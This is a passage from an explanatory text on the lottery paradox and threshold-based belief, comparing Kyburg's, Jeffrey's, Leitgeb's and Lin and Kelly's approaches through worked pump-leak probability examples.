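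The theorem also shows how probable the premises must be to guarantee a given probability for the conclusion. To guarantee a conclusion at 0.95, each of five premises needs a probability of 0.99, and each of a hundred needs 0.9995. For any one argument, sufficiently certain premises will make the conclusion as certain as anyone likes, but no threshold below 1 is high enough for arguments of every length. Makinson's later paper *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* partly rehabilitated the step from "A" and "B" to "A and B" as a "lossy" rule, which people may use, losing some certainty each time.

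### Cutting off early or late

The same loss occurs when a system rounds its probabilities to yes or no before it has finished reasoning, because later calculations can't recover the original values. Suppose the control room sends a technician when the probability of a fault reaches 0.4. If each pump's monitor applies this threshold and reports only yes or no, both report "no leak", because 0.3 and 0.2 are below 0.4, and no technician is sent. If the monitors pass on their probabilities instead, the control room calculates a probability of 0.44 for "some pump leaks" and sends a technician. The threshold is for deciding when to act, not what to believe, since "no pump leaks", at 0.56, would pass it too.

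Rounding each probability to a belief before reasoning can lead to a conclusion that is probably false, which is worse than missing a fault. Suppose ten pumps leak independently with probability 0.2 each, and we believe any statement whose probability is at least 0.75. If we apply this threshold to each pump separately, we believe that each one is dry and deduce that all ten are. If we instead calculate the probability that at least one pump leaks and then apply the threshold, we get 0.893 and believe that there is a leak.

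It is therefore better to calculate with probabilities for as long as possible and apply a threshold only to the probability of the final answer. DeepProbLog does this with its digit sums, since it never settles on the most likely reading of each image. But the shift leader can't know what the next shift will want to deduce from the note, so there is no final question at which to apply the threshold.

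### Giving up closure, or giving up belief

Bacchus and colleagues report an exhaustive analysis by David Poole, who showed that every system of default reasoning has to give up some desirable property, such as closure under "and", to handle a version of the lottery paradox.

Kyburg gave up closure. He held that it is fine to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but wrong to combine these beliefs. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014), which studies belief as probability above 1/2, does not treat this as a paradox, because two independent and uncertain sentences are always less likely to be true together than separately. In Silva's example, twelve independent claims each have probability 0.9, and the probability that all are true is 0.28. Closure would require a person who believes each claim to believe that all twelve are true, which she can see is probably false. Lissia, in *Against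 Belief Closure*, argues that the threshold rule isn't to blame, since Lewis Carroll's barbershop puzzle causes the same kind of trouble without it.

The drawback is that nobody can safely combine two beliefs without going back to their probabilities, which plain belief was supposed to make unnecessary. Bacchus and colleagues add that beliefs may then depend on wording alone. At a threshold of 0.6, the shift leader believes both statements in the note "a is dry; b is dry" but not the single statement "a and b are dry".

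Dropping closure also leaves another objection to the threshold rule unanswered. Many philosophers think it is irrational to believe outright that a lottery ticket has lost just because its chance of winning was tiny, however tiny. Silva calls this the problem of merely statistical evidence. Harman suggested that people don't believe the ticket will lose, but fully believe that it is very unlikely to win.

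Richard Jeffrey was ready to give up plain belief, because deciding what to do takes only probabilities and values. If sending a technician costs £100 and an undetected leak costs £500, a 0.44 probability of a leak makes the expected loss from not sending the technician £220, so the technician should go. Nobody has to believe that a pump leaks, or that none does. Jeffrey wrote in 1970 that Frank Ramsey, a founder of the theory of subjective probability, had "sucked the marrow out of the ordinary notion" of belief. But Jeffrey hoped somebody would show him there was more to it. The philosopher Mark Kaplan calls the demand to show this the Bayesian Challenge.

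Jeffrey's position is consistent, but it requires people to keep track of probabilities throughout every argument, and some philosophers doubt that people have those probabilities. Terence Horgan compares the theory of credences to alchemy. The challenge may also weaken if someone works out how people can make good decisions from plain beliefs alone, as Hanti Lin and Wolfgang Spohn have both tried to do.

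A third possibility is to set the threshold at 1. Closure then holds, because valid arguments preserve certainty. But a person who believes that Millard Fillmore was the thirteenth American president would have to accept a bet that wins her a dollar if she is right and costs her a million if she is wrong. She could also never change her mind by conditioning, because conditioning cannot lower a probability of 1, which is also why evidence cannot override a hard constraint.

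### Beliefs that survive new evidence

Hannes Leitgeb's *The Stability of Belief* (2017) keeps both the threshold rule and closure by letting the threshold depend on the probabilities. A sentence is *stable* if its probability stays above 1/2 when one learns anything compatible with it. A person picks a stable sentence as her strongest belief, uses its probability as the threshold, and believes everything that follows from it.

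In another machine room, both pumps are dry with probability 0.6, only a leaks with 0.25, only b leaks with 0.1, and both leak with 0.05. "Pump b is dry" is true in the first two worlds, so its probability is 0.85. The compatible evidence that lowers this probability most is that at least one pump leaks, which removes the world with 0.6. The sentence then has probability 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625, which is still above 1/2, so it is stable. A quicker test is to check that each world where the sentence is true is more probable than all the worlds where it is false put together. Here the less probable of the two true worlds has 0.25, and the false worlds total 0.15.

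| Threshold | Beliefs | Closed? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | "Both are dry" and all that follows | yes |
| 0.7 | "a is dry" (0.7) and "b is dry" (0.85), but not "both are dry" (0.6) | no |
| 0.85 | "b is dry" and all that follows | yes |
| 0.95 | "At most one leaks" and all that follows | yes |

Recent work shows that anyone who wants both principles is committed to something like Leitgeb's theory. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* that, when every world has a nonzero probability, the beliefs above a threshold are deductively closed exactly when the strongest of them passes the quick test. It follows that a strongest belief true in n worlds must have a probability above n / (n + 1), so one true in 99 worlds must have a probability above 0.99. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (July 2026) then showed in *Probabilistic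 Epistemic Spaces, Lockean Beliefs, Stable Beliefs and Change* that these strongest beliefs are exactly Leitgeb's stable ones.

They also describe a cautious way to accept new information. It raises the new sentence's probability only to the threshold and keeps relative probabilities the same among the worlds where the sentence is true and among those where it is false. Suppose a shift leader with a threshold of 0.95 believes that at most one pump leaks, and then accepts a report that pump a leaks. This raises the probability of "a leaks" from 0.3 to 0.95 and lowers that of "at most one leaks" to 0.84, so she drops her old belief. More generally, whenever such a revision adopts a new belief and ends in a closed set, the only beliefs left are the new sentence and what follows from it.

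In a fair lottery, only the whole set of outcomes is stable, because any smaller set leaves out a ticket that is as likely to win as each ticket in the set. Leitgeb's believer therefore has no opinion on whether ticket 1 will lose, and the paradox does not arise.

The scepticism spreads to beliefs that have nothing to do with the lottery. Suppose the shift leader extends her description of the machine room to include which of the 1,000 tickets wins. "Pump b is dry" is now true in 2,000 worlds, and the least probable of these has probability 0.00025, far less than the 0.15 total for the worlds where it is false. The sentence is no longer stable, and neither is any other sentence about the pumps that she isn't certain of. Leitgeb ties belief to a context, so she can leave the lottery out while she thinks about pumps. But someone has to decide what belongs in the context, and *Stability and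 Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* argues that the theory may be too sceptical for real life.

### Odds between answers

Lin and Kelly think the threshold rule has the wrong shape wherever the thresholds lie. Suppose ticket 1 wins with probability 1/2 and tickets 2 and 3 with 1/4 each, and the threshold is 3/4. "Ticket 2 loses" and "ticket 3 loses" both pass, so by closure a person who follows the rule also believes that ticket 1 will win. Then the organisers withdraw ticket 3. Ticket 1's probability of winning rises to 2/3, but the probability of "ticket 2 loses" falls to 2/3, which is below the threshold, so the person stops believing that ticket 1 will win. Giving different sentences different thresholds can fix this, but then a person may be sure to believe something whichever way a question turns out, yet not believe it beforehand. With three or more tickets, no choice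 of thresholds below 1 avoids both problems.

Their own rule compares the possible answers to a question with each other. In its simplest version, one rejects every answer less than a third as probable as the most likely one, and believes that the truth is among the rest. In the second machine room the most likely pattern has probability 0.6, so the rule rejects "only b leaks" and "both leak". This leaves the belief that b is dry, the same as Leitgeb's at 0.85.

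If the alarm now proves that some pump leaks, the two theories lead to different beliefs. The most likely remaining pattern is "only a leaks", at 0.25. "Only b leaks", at 0.1, is more than a third as likely, so it is no longer ruled out, while "both leak" still is. Lin and Kelly's believer therefore gives up "b is dry" and believes that exactly one pump leaks, which now has probability 0.875. Leitgeb's believer keeps "b is dry" and concludes that only a leaks, which now has probability 0.625.

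The odds rule has the advantage that conditioning never changes the odds between the remaining answers. A person can record which answers are more than three times as probable as which others, discard the probabilities, and still reach the same beliefs as someone who updates every probability before applying the rule. Adding the lottery to the description also leaves her beliefs about the pumps unchanged, because dividing every pattern among 1,000 equally likely tickets does not change the odds between patterns.

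Lin and Kelly's rule violates a principle called Preservation, which requires people to keep their old beliefs when the news is compatible with them. The alarm was compatible with "b is dry", but they think it is right to drop that belief because it rested mainly on "both are dry", which the alarm refuted. They also prove that, for a question with at least three answers, no sensible rule can match conditioning while satisfying both Preservation and Inclusion, which forbids concluding more than the old beliefs and the news jointly entail.

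The odds rule also sets no minimum probability for the resulting belief. Suppose ticket 1 in a lottery has a 0.04 chance of winning and each of 96 other tickets has a 0.01 chance. Each of the others is only a quarter as likely to win as ticket 1, so the rule rejects them all, and its user believes that ticket 1 will win, at a probability of 0.04. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who had proposed the rule earlier, rejected it because it lacked a justification in terms of decisions. Lin and Kelly's general version allows different odds and weights for different answers, and they hold that people accept beliefs only relative to a question. If the question is "which ticket wins?", the answer is ticket 1. If it is "does ticket 1 win?", "no" has a probability of 0.96, so the same person should believe that ticket 1 loses.
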